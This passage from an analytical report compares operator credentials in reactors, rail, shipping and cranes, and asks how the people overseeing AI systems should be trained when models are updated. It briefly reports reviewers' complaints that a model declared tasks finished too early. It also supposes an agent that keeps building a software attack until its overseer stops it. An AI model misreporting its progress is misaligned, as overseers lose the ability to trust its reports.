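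At these plants, "generally licensed" operators replace individually licensed ones, according to Perkins Coie's *NRC Finalizes New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework*. eCFR's *§ 53.810 Generally licensed reactor operators* grants the licence by rule to anyone whose job may involve working the controls, as long as they observe its restrictions. The licence covers each facility where the person works, and the NRC can suspend it for an individual.

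Even for the lighter licence, eCFR's *§ 53.815 Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs* requires the company to train operators, examine them at the start and re-examine them at intervals. The NRC must approve the programme before the company uses it. The company proposes the interval, whereas the maximum for individually licensed operators under Part 53 is 24 months. An operator who fails cannot perform licensed duties until she completes any necessary retraining and passes a retake.

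In CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations, these operators' duties still include understanding plant data, evaluating emergency conditions and starting a shutdown. One commenter argued that the simulator requirements were excessive because no safety function depended on the operators, and suggested replacing formal retesting with continuous qualification. The NRC disagreed because it wanted uniform conditions for all licensed operators and a periodic examination to verify that they had kept their knowledge. It did accept less oversight overall, because these plants matter less for safety and their operators have minimal effect on it.

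The NRC also rejected a proposal to add "digital software/controls" to the ways a plant could meet the fourth criterion. It wanted highly robust mechanisms, such as inherent features of the design or specifically engineered protections against human error. A reactor's safety systems can still include software, but a safeguard doesn't qualify a plant for the lighter regime just because it is software.

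This is the clearest official reasoning in any of the four industries for requiring less of an operator, but few AI systems would qualify. The developer would have to show that the system stays safe even if its overseer does nothing or does the wrong thing. A mammography tool that leaves the final decision to a radiologist would probably fail that test.

In April the NRC (2026) proposed Part 57, which would create a faster licensing route for microreactors and other reactors with comparable risks. The proposal is meant to carry out an executive order and a 2024 law.

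### Train drivers

A train driver may use several kinds of locomotive on several lines in one week, so a licence for a single machine would be of little use. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2007/59/EC* (2007) divides the credential into two parts. The directive applies to the main railway system, and member states may exempt metros, trams and some separate local networks.

The licence is the portable one of a train driver's two credentials. A national authority issues it, the driver owns it, and it is valid across the European Union for ten years. It shows that the driver is medically and psychologically fit and has a basic education and general professional knowledge. The general training does not cover particular vehicles or lines. Drivers have further medical checks at least every three years up to the age of 55 and every year after that.

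A train driver's employer issues and owns his certificate, which lists the types of rolling stock he may drive and the infrastructure he may drive on. He has to pass an examination on each. For a vehicle, he must know its controls, test its brakes, locate faults and judge whether the train can continue after an incident. For a line, he must know things such as its signals, speed limits and gradients. He also needs a working command of a language that the line's manager uses.

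The employer must recheck a driver's knowledge of rolling stock and infrastructure at least every three years. It must also recheck route knowledge when a driver has been away from the route for more than a year. The directive has no similar absence rule for vehicles, so a driver could go two years without using a particular locomotive and still have it on the certificate.

It also leaves the employer largely responsible for deciding whether drivers need more training or a new entry on their certificates after a locomotive refit or software change. Each company sets its own procedures for issuing and updating certificates, within a safety management system that the national authority supervises. A driver who disagrees with a decision about his certificate can ask for a review and then appeal outside the company.

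When a driver leaves his job, he keeps his licence but his certificate lapses. He also keeps a certified copy of the certificate and the records of his training and experience, which a new employer must take into account. As in nuclear power, the new employer must confirm that he is competent on the specific equipment but doesn't have to treat an experienced person as a beginner.

The directive also makes exceptions for diversions and deliveries of new trains, when a driver without a certificate for a line may drive on it if a driver who has one sits next to him. A hospital could similarly pair each radiologist, in the first days after an AI update, with a colleague who had already worked with the new version.

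Accident statistics are weak evidence of whether the two-part credential works, because automatic systems that stop a train after it passes a red signal have spread over the same period. Those systems would reduce accidents whatever certificates drivers held.

The EU's rules for certifying train drivers may soon change. Trackopedia's *EC plans regulation on Train Drivers Directive from 2026* reports that the European Commission planned to propose a directly applicable regulation in the second quarter of 2026. In June, *Revision of Directive 2007/59/EC on the certification of train drivers* (2026), by the rail infrastructure managers' association EIM, still described the proposal as forthcoming.

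Railway companies want to keep control of the part of a driver's credentials that covers particular vehicles and routes. CER's *Train Drivers’ Directive* (2026), from the association that represents them, proposes a certificate in three parts. Officially recognised bodies would train and examine drivers on the elements common to Europe and on the signalling principles and language of their area. The employer would handle vehicles and individual routes, and the directive would not cover route knowledge. CER's members would gain discretion, so their support for the plan is weak evidence that it would be safe.

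CER gives a good example of how narrow requirements burden operators. A freight train from Antwerp to Duisburg travels less than 200 kilometres, but its operator must either find a driver trained in three languages or change drivers on the way. For fully automated trains, CER accepts that the qualifications control-centre staff need are an open question and asks for a study before any rules.

### Electronic charts on ships

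An Electronic Chart Display and Information System (ECDIS) shows a ship's position on a digital chart and can warn the crew when the route ahead crosses shallow water. Many manufacturers make these systems, and their menus and alarms differ. An officer who changes ships may find a different make on the new one.

Since its 2010 amendments, the international convention on seafarers' training has required officers who navigate ships fitted with electronic chart systems (ECDIS) to have training in them. The training is generic, so an officer who learned on one manufacturer's simulator may serve on a ship with another's equipment. Many courses follow a model from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, that takes about 40 hours. National maritime authorities issue the officers' certificates, which need revalidation at least every five years.

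The shipping company is responsible for training on the specific equipment. International safety management rules require it to familiarise crew with their duties when they join a ship, and inspectors commonly ask for evidence that officers know the installed ECDIS. That evidence may come from a manufacturer's course, a computer course or a structured handover on board. The convention doesn't create a separate certificate for each make.

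Software updates do not suspend an officer's certificate. Under IMO guidance, shipowners should keep ECDIS software in line with current chart standards, because an outdated system may not display new chart features correctly. If an update changes how the equipment works, the company has to decide whether officers need to be familiarised with it again.

Two groundings suggest that officers need training in their ship's navigation system, but that training may not be enough. The cargo ship CFL Performer ran onto a sandbank off the English coast in 2008. Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch found that none of the ship's watchkeeping officers had received training in ECDIS, the electronic chart system. When the tanker Ovit grounded in the Dover Strait in 2013, its officers had received training in the system on their ship, but the investigators found that they could not use it effectively.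 A junior officer had planned a route across a bank, nobody had checked it properly, the safety settings were unsuitable and the audible alarm did not work.

The Ovit case is evidence that type-specific training is not enough. Attending a course on the right equipment did not guarantee competence, and a test that required officers to identify a dangerous route might have revealed the gap. But the missing check by a senior officer and the silent alarm were failures of management and maintenance, which would have been dangerous even with a better-trained crew.

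The British investigators and their Danish counterparts later studied ordinary use through interviews and observation on ships. Their 2021 report described officers who valued seeing the ship's position in real time but used many of the safety functions only minimally. The officers had learned to silence or ignore warnings because alarms of little relevance were frequent. The study doesn't show how often this causes accidents, but it suggests that much of the trouble comes from the equipment's design and would remain after more training courses.

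### Making the equipment more alike

Making displays more alike is an alternative to more training if officers struggle because every manufacturer's display is different. Navigators' organisations spent years promoting "S-mode", originally the idea that an officer could switch any make of equipment to one standard display. The IMO agreed a narrower version in 2019. Its guidelines standardise icons, terms and abbreviations, group related information and make essential functions quick to reach. They also cover default settings, so that an officer joining a ship can return the display to a known state. The standards apply to new ECDIS and radar equipment installed from 2024.

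This is attractive because it helps every officer on every ship with the equipment, without an examiner or an expiry date. But it is slow, because ships last for decades and equipment installed before 2024 can keep its old display. It is too early to expect an effect in accident records.

A common display also does not remove some hazards. Standard icons would not have made anyone check Ovit's route. This limitation is greater for AI systems. If vendors agreed on where to show the version number, how to express confidence and how a user overrides a result, users would learn a new tool faster. But two mammography tools with identical screens could still miss different cancers, and the radiologist would have to learn about that difference in some other way.

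### Crane operators

In the United States, regulators and the construction industry argued for years over how specific a crane operator's certificate should be. In 2010 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, issued a rule that it interpreted as requiring certification by both lifting capacity and type of crane, such as a tower crane or a mobile crane with a telescopic boom. Many operators already held certificates by type alone, which would not have been enough under OSHA's interpretation.

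At meetings OSHA held in 2013, many people in the industry objected to adding crane capacity to the certification. They compared certification to a new driver's licence, which shows that the holder has basic skills. A larger crane may be harder to operate, but so may the same crane with a longer boom or a load the operator can't see. OSHA postponed the certification requirement twice while it reconsidered.

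The final rule, in November 2018, allowed certification by type or by type and capacity. It also made permanent the employer's duty to assess operators, which OSHA had planned to end once certification became compulsory. Most operators now get their certificate from an independent testing organisation, and it lasts up to five years. The employer must then evaluate each operator on the equipment she will use and the work she will do.

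The evaluation must cover the crane's safety devices, operational aids, software, size and configuration, including boom length, attachments and counterweights. It must also cover any special lifts in the job. The employer records who carried it out, when, and on what make, model and configuration. These requirements make it the narrowest check in the four industries. It is also the only one whose legal text names software as something the operator has to know.

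Under the crane rule, an operator may move to another machine without a new evaluation if the employer can demonstrate that the new machine doesn't require substantially different skills, knowledge or ability to recognise and avoid risk. The FAA's evaluators ask a similar question about a new aircraft, but they have test pilots and agreed criteria, while a construction firm must rely on its own judgement. The crane operator's evaluation has no fixed expiry date, but the employer must retrain and re-evaluate an operator whose performance shows a need for it.

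Some evidence suggests that certification helps. OSHA noted that crane deaths fell after California and Ontario, Canada, made training or certification compulsory. But these are before-and-after comparisons, California's numbers were small, and other safety measures could explain part of the decline. The comparisons also cover only the effect of having a credential, and OSHA had little evidence that listing crane capacity on it made anyone safer. That was one reason it dropped the capacity requirement.

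### Where narrow credentials took hold

| Scheme | Scope | Issuer | Renewal | After a modification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US reactor operator, Part 55 | Named facility and controls | NRC | Six years, with a yearly operating test | Employer trains licensed operators |
| Generally licensed operator, Part 53 | Facilities where the person works | NRC, by general rule | Employer proposes the exam interval | Employer revises the training |
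| EU train driver | General licence, plus named vehicles and lines | National authority, then employer | Ten years, then checks every three | Employer decides under its own procedures |
| Ship's officer, ECDIS | Any make, plus familiarisation on board | Maritime authority, then company | Five years, with no fixed term for familiarisation | Company decides on more familiarisation |
| US crane operator | Crane type, plus the actual machine and work | Usually an independent tester, then employer | Five years, with re-evaluation when needed | Employer judges whether the skills differ |

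Reactor operators have the narrowest official credential, and such a narrow credential is unusually practical in their industry. A plant keeps the same basic design for decades and its operators tend to stay for years, so the company can justify the cost of a simulator that copies one control room. A severe accident can also harm people far beyond the site, and Three Mile Island drew attention to the weaknesses of the old training. Railway equipment is long-lived too, but each driver uses more of it, so a list of vehicles and lines suits drivers better than a separate licence for each.

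Ships and cranes vary far more than reactors do, and their crews and operators often move between them. Their regulators require a broad credential from an outside body and leave the employer to decide who is qualified on specific equipment. A crane's configuration can change from one job to the next, so an official certificate for each configuration would quickly go out of date. Comparing so few industries can't prove that variety and mobility caused the difference, since accidents, lobbying and older national practice also shaped the rules.

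Many AI systems are closer to cranes than to reactors because they change quickly, there are many of them, and one person may supervise several. Applied to AI, the crane rule would require an outside credential for a class of tools, plus the employer's evaluation on the installed version. Its weakness is that the employer who judges the operator also needs her at work. The NRC also relies on employers' examinations, but it approves the programme in advance, inspects the records and can test the operators itself. OSHA requires a construction firm to keep a record of the evaluation available at the worksite but doesn't approve the evaluation beforehand.

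## When an AI system has changed enough to count as a different one

A person overseeing an AI system may not know that it has changed, unlike a construction firm that moves an operator to another crane. The firm has to judge whether the new crane takes different skills, but it knows the crane is new.

### Changes that keep the old name

Retraining a model changes its weights, the numbers that turn an input into an output. The developer or the organisation using the system can also change any other part of the deployed system without changing the weights, including its tools, its permissions and the threshold at which a score triggers an alert. Either kind of change can produce new errors for the overseer to catch.

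In May 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant, one of the models in ChatGPT, to write more naturally, with fewer long or bullet-heavy answers. The update also removed canvas, a workspace for editing documents. *GPT-5.5 Instant Update; ChatGPT Canvas Discontinued; o3 and GPT 4.5 Retiring* (tech234a, 2026) reposts the release notes. The model kept its name, but anyone who had learned to treat a rambling answer as a warning sign could no longer rely on it.

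The safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, changed while its name stayed the same. *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Moon, 2026) reports that Anthropic suspended all access days after the June 2026 launch to comply with a government order that cited national security. Fable 5 came back on July 1 with a new classifier, a filter that looks for misuse. The classifier blocks the technique that prompted the order in over 99 per cent of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* (Montti, 2026) notes that it may also flag harmless requests. If an agent running on Fable 5 stopped halfway through a job in July, its overseer would have had to consider whether the new classifier was the cause.

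Two versions in use at the same time can also share a name but behave differently. *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab* (Levytam, 2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026 and then put a version tuned for conversation into ChatGPT's Chat tab. Reviewers who tried GPT-6.2 before its release may not have used the final product. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that they complained of unproductive loops and of the model declaring tasks finished too early, and that OpenAI replied that some of them had missed last-minute improvements.

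Some model names are meant to refer to different versions over time. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists "daybreak-blue-latest" and "daybreak-red-latest", which approved security defenders use to access its models. By convention, a name ending in "latest" points to the newest version, so a customer's software can switch models without anyone at the customer changing it.

### How fast versions come and go

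Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 about twelve weeks later on September 1, and Fable 5.2 about ten weeks after that on November 9. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives the earliest date the company might retire each model, which for Fable 5.1 and 5.2 is exactly a year after release. If the dates for Opus, another Anthropic model line, are also a year after release, Anthropic released five versions of Opus between February and September.

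OpenAI has released models at a similar pace. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December, according to 9to5Mac. GPT-6 Astra followed in September 2026, and by mid-November OpenAI had added GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and the two GPT-6.2 models.

Overseers encounter new versions less often than these dates suggest, because customers who build on a model through a programming interface can usually stay with the one they chose. Anthropic had 16 models in active service in early December 2026, and a company that picked Opus 4.6 in February could still be using it. People who use a finished product have less choice. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* records that GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT on March 11, 2026, about four months after its launch. The same model will remain available through the programming interface until April 2027.

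Developers eventually retire old versions, and everyone using them has to move to another. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice and, according to its *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations*, has deprecated most models around a year after release. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for generally available models, three months for specialised variants and as little as two weeks for previews, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline.

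The retirement of Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows what can happen when a customer waits to upgrade. Anthropic announced the retirement on September 30, 2026, and carried it out on November 30. The recommended replacement, Sonnet 5.5, was released two days before the announcement, if its dates follow the usual pattern. A company still using Sonnet 4.5 would have skipped two versions by switching to Sonnet 5.5, and its overseers would have had 61 days to get used to the new model.

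A credential for a single version would therefore last a year or two at most, whereas a reactor operator's licence can last six. Requests to a retired Claude model fail, so an employer that wants to compare how well its staff oversee the old and new versions has to do so during the notice period before the old one is retired.

### One model under two names

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as "the same underlying model". Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users. Mythos is for organisations that Anthropic has approved for work in cybersecurity or biomedical research.

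Suppose a credential covered a model regardless of what surrounds it. Someone qualified on Fable 5.2 could then oversee Mythos 5.2 with no further training. That seems fine for an accountant who checks an agent's spreadsheets, since she would probably notice little difference, but much less reasonable for a security analyst whose agent hunts for software flaws. A safeguard on Fable may stop the agent before it builds a working attack, while on Mythos the agent may carry on until the analyst stops it. She may never have practised doing so, because the safeguard on Fable stopped the agent for her.

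Tying the credential to the product name creates a different problem. The accountant would have to requalify to use Mythos for the same spreadsheets, but nobody would have had to relearn anything when Fable 5 returned with its new classifier.

US pilot rules avoid both problems by defining a type partly by how the aircraft handles. The equivalent test for AI would be whether the system behaves differently, in ways that matter, on the tasks the credential holder oversees. That seems to be the right test, but it takes more work than checking a version number because someone has to measure the behaviour, and the result may differ between the accountant and the analyst.

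### Two legal tests of sameness

Regulators already have to decide whether an updated AI product is still the one they assessed. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system, one whose purpose could put safety or rights at risk, must complete a conformity assessment before selling it. The assessment must show that the system meets requirements such as accuracy, robustness and human oversight. If the system later undergoes a "substantial modification", it needs a new assessment.

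Under the criteria set out in *Update Opacity*, an AI system counts as a different one when its intended purpose changes, such as from supporting a decision to making it automatically. It also counts as different after a change that the provider did not foresee in the original assessment and that affects compliance with the requirements. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider planned, documented and had assessed in advance do not count.

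The American equivalent for medical devices is the predetermined change control plan. The Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended modifications, their impact, and how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them. The FDA reviews the plan when it reviews the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission for each.

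Both tests are sensible ways to regulate a product. If manufacturers had to submit a new application every time they retrained a model, they would put off improvements that patients need. But an update can stay within a product's approval and still leave its users' habits out of date, and manufacturers that plan their updates carefully will have fewer that require a new application.

Suppose a plan allowed any new version of a mammography tool that gave its top score to at least as many cancers as the old one. An update like the one in Norway would easily pass on the cancers found at screening, despite the 11 that lost the top score. A radiologist who had learned to look less carefully at mammograms with lower scores would be slightly more likely to miss a cancer, and no regulator would have asked whether she knew of the added risk. A manufacturer can include user notices and training in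 its plan, but a planned change doesn't oblige a hospital to recheck its staff.

### Why users cannot work out the change themselves

When the new version scores an examination differently, the radiologist has to decide whether the system has improved or got worse on that kind of case. Under Hatherley's definition of update opacity, even experts who inspect the model generally cannot say why the same input now produces a different output.

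Conflicting scores from different versions pose a problem beyond the usual complaint that AI is a black box. Some tools draw a heat map over an image to show which areas influenced the score. The map describes only the current version, so even a doctor who reads it well can't learn from it why last month's version gave a different score. Hatherley expects that some users will be too tired to resolve such conflicts and will assume the newer version is right.

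He considers the objection that this is a double standard, since colleagues change their minds and clinical guidelines change too. He answers that a colleague can explain herself, while small changes to a model can have large effects for reasons that are hard to find. This answer is weaker for agents built on language models, which readily generate a reason when asked. But that reason may not be the real one, and the current model has no special information about how its predecessor worked.

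Developers could instead limit how much changes. Hatherley describes a compatibility score, which is the share of the old version's correct cases that the new version also gets right. If a top score for a cancer counts as right, Transpara's compatibility on the screen-detected cancers in Norway was 631 out of 642, or 98.3 per cent. This result is reassuring about the update, but it doesn't help anyone recognise the other 11 cases when they come up.

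### Announcing only the changes that matter

If vendors announced every update, a radiologist with six AI tools, each updated every two months, would get 36 notices a year. Ships' officers who got too many chart alarms learned to silence them, and she might do the same with update notices. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley propose a rule for choosing which updates to tell users about.

One approach first separates tolerable changes, which stay within what the provider foresaw and a regulator or assessor accepted, from all others. Any other change calls for reassessment, a return to the old version or some other escalation. The rule applies to tolerable changes, which the law would otherwise not address.

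Next, the provider draws up a trustworthiness profile, which lists the qualities the system needs in its setting and how to measure each one. These might include accuracy, security, stability across groups of patients or how well human oversight works. The measurements at any time t form a list of numbers, m(t). A function L sorts that list into one of a few levels, so the system's trustworthiness level is T(t) = L(m(t)).

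The levels are meant to prevent small fluctuations from setting off one review after another. In the paper's toy example, accuracy is the only quality, and the boundaries between the three levels are at 0.68 and 0.9. A system that slips from 0.96 to 0.93 stays at the top level. If it falls below 0.9, it drops a level and someone has to act.

An update can leave the system on the same step and still unsettle its users, so the proposal also measures the distance, Δ, between the profile at deployment and the current profile. If Δ exceeds a threshold, ε, the provider discloses the update. One simple version of Δ is the sum of the absolute differences between the two profiles' measurements.

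The paper's medical example is a tool that reads brain scans and clinical data from patients with a suspected stroke and recommends treating them on site, transferring them to a specialist centre, or monitoring them. After eight months, a firmware upgrade to the hospitals' scanners changes the images, so the provider retrains the model on newer cases and adjusts its decision threshold. Overall performance improves slightly, but the tool now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients with moderate stroke scores, and borderline cases switch between recommendations more often.

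Under the proposal, doctors would see a banner in the tool stating that the model had changed and that transfer recommendations for patients over 75 might differ. With one tap, they could see which recommendations had changed and in which direction, and auditors would get a fuller log. Without the banner, a junior doctor might act on a recommendation four days after the update, unaware of the change, and the patient might deteriorate. The provider could show that the tool was within its approval, and the hospital could show that it had trained its staff at the start, but neither could show that the doctor knew about the change.

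The proposal is a good answer to overload, but much depends on which measures the profile includes. In an invented example, an update raises a stroke tool's sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.91 and its specificity from 0.85 to 0.86, so Δ is 0.02. With ε at 0.05, no banner appears. If the profile also includes the share of patients over 75 whom the tool would transfer, and that share rises from 0.30 to 0.38, Δ becomes 0.10 and the banner appears, even though the update is the same. As with MCAS on the 737 MAX, a dangerous difference shows up only if someone thought to look for it.

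The provider would also benefit from a high threshold, since each notice prompts questions. As a safeguard, Ferrario and Hatherley would require the provider to document any decision not to disclose, so that reviewers can examine it later.

Choosing a baseline is also difficult. Measuring change from the original deployment catches small changes that accumulate slowly. But if a later update restored the original behaviour, Δ would fall almost to zero and no notice would go out, even though users had spent months adapting to the altered version. It would be better to measure from the version each overseer last trained on, which requires a record of that training that a system-specific credential would provide.

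A notice also doesn't give the overseer practice with the new version. The banner would be only Level A, the lightest of the FAA's training levels. The proposal asks users or their organisations to acknowledge the notice, which would make accountability clearer but might also shift the blame to a doctor who tapped "OK" in the middle of the night. Ferrario and Hatherley leave testing how such notices affect users to future work. A credentialing scheme could use their measurements and add a second, higher threshold, above which the overseer must practise with the new version before relying on it.

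### Sorting five changes to one agent

In this invented example, an AI agent in a hospital's accounts department reads suppliers' invoices, matches them to orders and prepares payments. A clerk approves each payment.

| Change | What is new for the clerk | Likely minimum retraining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New wording: her manager rewrites the instructions to make emails to suppliers friendlier | Probably nothing | A short note, once someone has confirmed that the agent still queries the same invoices |
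| New tool: the agent can search the web for suppliers' details | It may pick up false details from a fake site | Practice at spotting payments that rest on a bad search result |
| Wider permissions: the agent can edit suppliers' bank details, which it could previously only read | One error can now misdirect every later payment | Practice at finding and reversing an edit, followed by a check |
| Retrained model: the vendor replaces the model and nothing else | Unknown until someone compares the two | Anything from a note to a full course |
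| New autonomous mode: the agent pays invoices overnight, and the clerk reviews a sample in the morning | She has to choose what to inspect, and she finds errors after the money has gone | Full requalification |

Clerks need substantial new training for the wider permissions and the autonomous mode, even though the model is the same in both cases. A credential tied to the model would not require that training. The retrained model could require the least new training, although it sounds like the biggest change. A sensible employer would find out by giving clerks test invoices before briefing them, as the FAA tests pilots in a new aircraft variant before training them on it.

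Aviation's method works less well from there on. The FAA's test pilots fly a list of manoeuvres from a proficiency check, and the list covers most of what matters because an aircraft does a limited number of things. The clerk's agent has no such list, because suppliers send invoices in new formats, staff give it new jobs, and it may take different steps on the same invoice twice. Changes can also create risks in combination. The web search and the power to edit bank details are each manageable alone, but together they let someone with a fake website redirect the hospital's money. Five changes make ten possible pairs, as well as larger combinations.

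An aircraft manufacturer can also list what it changed, as Boeing could have done with MCAS. A developer that retrains a model often can't list every change in the model's behaviour, because it didn't choose each one. The aircraft comparison fits better for the new tool, the permissions and the autonomous mode, because somebody introduced them on purpose and can describe them.

For the retrained model, the hospital would have to compile a substitute list from its own work. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests through both models and compare the results before switching. The hospital could use last year's invoices, which would show where the models' results differ on ordinary business. But those invoices would include few of the rare frauds the clerk is there to catch, and the comparison would not show whether she notices the new model's mistakes.

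## Whether competence carries over to a new version

A clerk who has spent a year approving an agent's invoices keeps some of her competence when the vendor replaces the model. Some of her skills have little to do with the agent, but others apply only to the version she knows.

| Part of her competence | Example | What could undo it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Domain knowledge | She knows what each supplier usually charges | A change in the business |
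| Checking habits | She opens the original order before approving a payment | A new version whose mistakes don't show up in the order |
| Interface skill | She can stop or reverse a payment in seconds | A redesigned screen |
| Knowledge of failures | She knows the agent misreads credit notes | Any retraining of the model |

An accountancy qualification covers an accountant's domain knowledge, and a credential for a whole class of tools could cover checking habits. Only a system-specific credential is good evidence of interface skill and knowledge of how the system fails. Researchers have rarely measured these four parts of competence separately, but they have studied pilots, surgeons and drivers who had to switch equipment.

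### Positive and negative transfer

Transfer of training is the effect that learning in one setting has on performance in another. In *Factors Related to Negative Transfer of Training in Safety-Critical Professions*, Pennings, Landman and Groen (2025) call it positive when the earlier learning helps, zero when it makes no difference and negative when it worsens performance.

Doing "worse" on the new equipment can mean doing worse than one did on the old, or worse than a newcomer who never learned the old equipment. Only in the second case would a person be better off without her experience. A surgeon whose results dip on a new machine may still be far better than a beginner, in which case she needs some retraining but not the full course.

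Negative transfer is most likely when two tasks look alike but work differently, because people apply the old method without noticing that it no longer fits. An AI update that keeps the same name and screen is a good example.

Good evidence of negative transfer is scarce. Pennings and colleagues found only about a dozen recent studies, most of them in laboratories. Anecdotes are common but can mislead. In 2009 a Colgan Air turboprop crashed near Buffalo, New York, after its captain pulled back on the controls as it neared a stall. A Wall Street Journal article, excerpted in PRISM's *Risks Associated With Pilots Flying Dissimilar Aircraft* (2014), linked this to a manoeuvre he had learned on another model. But US accident investigators had already concluded that he was probably not deliberately attempting that manoeuvre, and that his actions were more consistent with startle and confusion.

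Because there were so few experiments, Pennings and colleagues interviewed ten training experts, eight of them from aviation. Some warned that people fall back on old habits under stress. One recalled that pilots who had repeatedly practised aborting a take-off after an engine failure also aborted after a burst tyre about nine times in ten, even though the weakened brakes could not stop the aircraft on the runway. All the experts agreed that their industries do not commonly measure the effects of training, so there may be no better figure than this one person's recollection.

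### Pilots who fly two types

Airlines often have the same pilots fly two aircraft types or variants, a practice called mixed-fleet flying. Under an FAA-approved programme, a pilot can typically go three months without flying one of them. She may fly only one aircraft for almost three months and then fly the other the next morning.

Beth Lyall and Christopher Wickens tested a harsher case in a paper that PRISM quotes at length. Pilots flew only one aircraft type for six months, then had to fly the other without refresher training. Lyall and Wickens focused on unusual situations, such as missed approaches and engine failures, where their comparison of the two aircraft predicted the most trouble. They also counted performance differences that conventional statistical tests would have hidden.

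Old habits made performance worse in only a small proportion of the comparisons, though in more of them after the longer gap. Much of the trouble arose because the two aircraft had different procedures for an engine failure during take-off, which led to different procedures for a missed approach. Lyall and Wickens expected harmonising the procedures to remove most of the variability they had seen in the manoeuvres.

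This is fairly good evidence that skilled people can switch between similar machines. But airlines train mixed-fleet pilots on both aircraft, whereas an overseer whose tool changed overnight has had no training on the new version. These two aircraft also shared a manufacturer and many features. And the experiment tested use more than oversight, since the pilots were flying the aircraft rather than judging whether software had made a mistake.

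Lyall and New (2005), in *Analysis Methods for Determining the Safety Consequences of Mixed-Fleet Flying*, explain how to decide which differences to test. For the Boeing 767-400 and 777, they tested the risks that could seriously affect a pilot's performance and left minor ones for the airline to address in its procedures and training.

Others are more worried about mixed fleets. The international federation of pilots' associations, IFALPA, opposes them in *Mixed Fleet Flying* (2015) because differences in handling, layout and procedures make it hard for pilots to stay highly competent. IFALPA represents the people who have to do the extra learning, so its position is weaker evidence than an experiment. In *Mixed-fleet flying in commercial aviation*, Soo, Mavin and Roth (2016) observed pilots who flew a single aircraft type with two different flight decks. They concluded that each flight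 deck and its crew worked as a different system.

Overriding automation also takes knowledge of the particular equipment. Aviation Week's *Negative Habit Transfer, Part 1* describes two accidents caused in part by pilots' improper attempts to override the autopilot. It lists being qualified on several aircraft at once as one of business aviation's weak points.

People can miss a wrong answer from a computer, as an accident in Melbourne showed. On March 20, 2009, the crew of an Emirates Airbus A340 used a laptop to calculate their take-off speeds and engine power. The first officer entered the aircraft's weight as 262.9 tonnes instead of 362.9. The laptop produced figures for an aircraft 100 tonnes lighter, and the crew completed their checks without noticing the error. The aircraft ran past the end of the runway before it took off, then hit a light and several antennae.

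Australian investigators found that crews in similar incidents also could not tell whether their take-off figures were reasonable. Mixed-fleet flying appeared to make this harder. A speed that is sensible for one variant can be badly wrong for another, so a pilot who flies several has to learn a separate rule of thumb for each. A radiologist who has used three versions of a tool in two years could have the same difficulty recognising a normal score. *Update Opacity* calls this kind of knowledge "accumulated calibration", which can go out of date when the system changes.

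### Surgeons who change robots

In robotic surgery, the surgeon controls instruments inside the patient from a console. The da Vinci robot long dominated the market, but hospitals can now buy others, such as the Hugo and the Versius. Studies of surgeons who switch robots are mainly evidence about interface skill, because the surgeon directs the robot's movements and has no machine judgement to check.

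Liu, Burr and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing effectiveness and skill transferability in multi-platform simulated training*, screened 609 studies and found only five that fitted their question. Each had 10 to 71 participants, and the reviewers rated the risk of bias as moderate in three and serious in two.

Ghazi and colleagues ran one of the five studies in 2023. Fifteen urologists practised joining the bladder to the urethra on a 3D-printed model, first with a da Vinci robot that works through several incisions and then, within two weeks, with one that works through a single incision. Assessors scored their general robotic skill and the quality of the join.

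| Group (five people each) | Experience | General skill, old to new robot | Quality of the join, old to new robot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novices | Fewer than 10 cases on the old robot, none on the new | 17.3 to 18.1 | 15.9 to 16.3 |
| "Intermediates" | More than 250 on the old, none on the new | 27.0 to 24.1 | 26.9 to 21.8 |
| "Experts" | More than 250 on the old, more than 50 on the new | 27.0 to 25.0 | 25.7 to 23.7 |

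The groups that Liu and colleagues compared don't really support their conclusion that novices and experts transfer their skills well and people in between struggle, possibly because of entrenched habits. The "intermediates" were very experienced surgeons using the new robot for the first time. The "experts" had already used it, so their scores don't show how well they would have done on first use, and the novices had little skill to lose.

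A simpler reading is that most, but not all, of the experienced surgeons' skill carried over. The "intermediates" did clearly worse on the new robot than on the old one, but they still scored six points higher than the novices on general skill. They needed practice on the new robot, but much less than a beginner would. This conclusion is tentative because each group had only five people.

Another study in the review suggests that some skill carries over from one surgical robot to another. Sighinolfi and colleagues had 71 people move objects on a Hugo simulator. Surgeons with da Vinci experience took a median of 38.5 seconds, compared with 60 seconds for people with no surgical experience. They were also significantly faster than surgeons who did keyhole surgery without a robot, although only six of those surgeons took part. This supports a credential for a class of equipment over one for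 a single product. But a robot's design can also make a task harder for people who have no habits to unlearn. In a third study, all 27 novices finished a task on one da Vinci model within three minutes, and none finished it on the Versius, which puts all its controls on the handheld units.

Results from real operations depend on what the researchers measured. *Skills transfer from the DaVinci system to the Hugo RAS system* (Olsen, Karas and colleagues, 2024) followed one surgeon who had removed more than 1,000 prostates with a da Vinci. The surgeon was about as fast with the Hugo, but 53 per cent of the Hugo patients had further contact with the hospital for minor complications, against 18 per cent of the da Vinci patients, and more Hugo patients were incontinent three months later. The study had only 30 patients, so these differences could be due to chance, but a test of speed alone would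 not have found them.

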